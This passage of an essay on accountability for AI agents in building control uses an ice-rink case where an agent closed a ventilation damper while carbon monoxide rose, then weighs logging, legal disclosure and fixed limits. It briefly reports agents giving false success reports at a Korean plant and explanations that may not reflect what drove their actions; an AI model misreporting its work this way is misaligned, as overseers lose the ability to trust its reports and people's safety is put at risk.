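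| Independent readings | When the damper closed and the carbon monoxide began to rise |
| Approver, and what the screen displayed | The operator saw only the energy saving |
| Time available | Forty requests in an hour, and six seconds on this one |

The log should take the command and the readings from the equipment. Zhu and Cai recommend checking results against the observed state rather than asking the model whether it succeeded, and the false reports at the Korean plant show why. The log should also include the agent's explanation, but only as a record of what the operator saw. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning an agent gives may not reflect what drove its action.

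The software also has to save the model's output, because an investigator can't always recreate it later, especially if the provider has retired that version.

A partial log can shift blame onto the operator. If the rink had recorded only the command, the time and the name of the operator who approved it, the log would have helped to create a moral crumple zone, because no one else would be named in it. An investigator also needs to know the operator's workload and what was on the screen to trace responsibility back to the managers and designers.

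Under Germany's new law, courts can also order disclosure from companies that aren't being sued, such as suppliers and software providers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A defendant may have to create a document by compiling information it already has. But the directive's disclosure rule covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it is weaker against a company that never kept a log. Businesses that install such agents should therefore require record-keeping in their contracts.

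Matheson advises makers of medical products to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance, and who decides when to fix it. A rink could do the same for its damper limits, so that a named person is responsible for each decision before anything goes wrong.

### What does accountability cost?

People often complain that accountability makes automation less efficient, and this is plainly true of approvals. Forty requests an hour, day and night, come to about 350,000 a year. Spending 30 seconds to review each one properly would take 2,920 hours and cost about €70,000 at €24 an hour. Matthias makes a similar point about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available, arguing that if an expert could check every such machine, nobody would need the machines.

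Records are much cheaper. If each request takes 50 kilobytes, a year of them comes to about 17.5 gigabytes, and ten years would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Ten years is a sensible period to plan for, because the right to compensation under the directive normally expires after that time, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The larger costs are connecting the sensors, protecting the log from tampering, and paying someone to read it. The log also reduces privacy, since it records how fast each operator works and may reveal who was in the building.

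But a log would not have opened the damper. A fixed limit would have, and its cost is the energy it wastes. Suppose a minimum opening lets in one cubic metre of air per second, and the outdoor air is 10 °C colder than the hall. Heating that air takes

1.2 kg/m³ × 1 m³/s × 1 kJ/(kg·°C) × 10 °C = 12 kW

Over a 12-hour day this is 144 kWh, or about €14 if heat costs €0.10 per kWh. The rink could reduce the cost by having the carbon monoxide meter control the damper, closing it further when the air is clean and opening it when it isn't. That would be safer than the approval step and would probably save most of the energy the agent was trying to save.

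Logs and fixed limits can therefore provide a good deal of accountability with little loss of efficiency, at least for routine decisions with a known hazard. They help less with unusual decisions, where nobody has set a suitable limit and a person needs time to think. If the rink wanted to hold a motor show on the ice, for example, someone would have to work out how much fresh air the engines required, which might take an afternoon.
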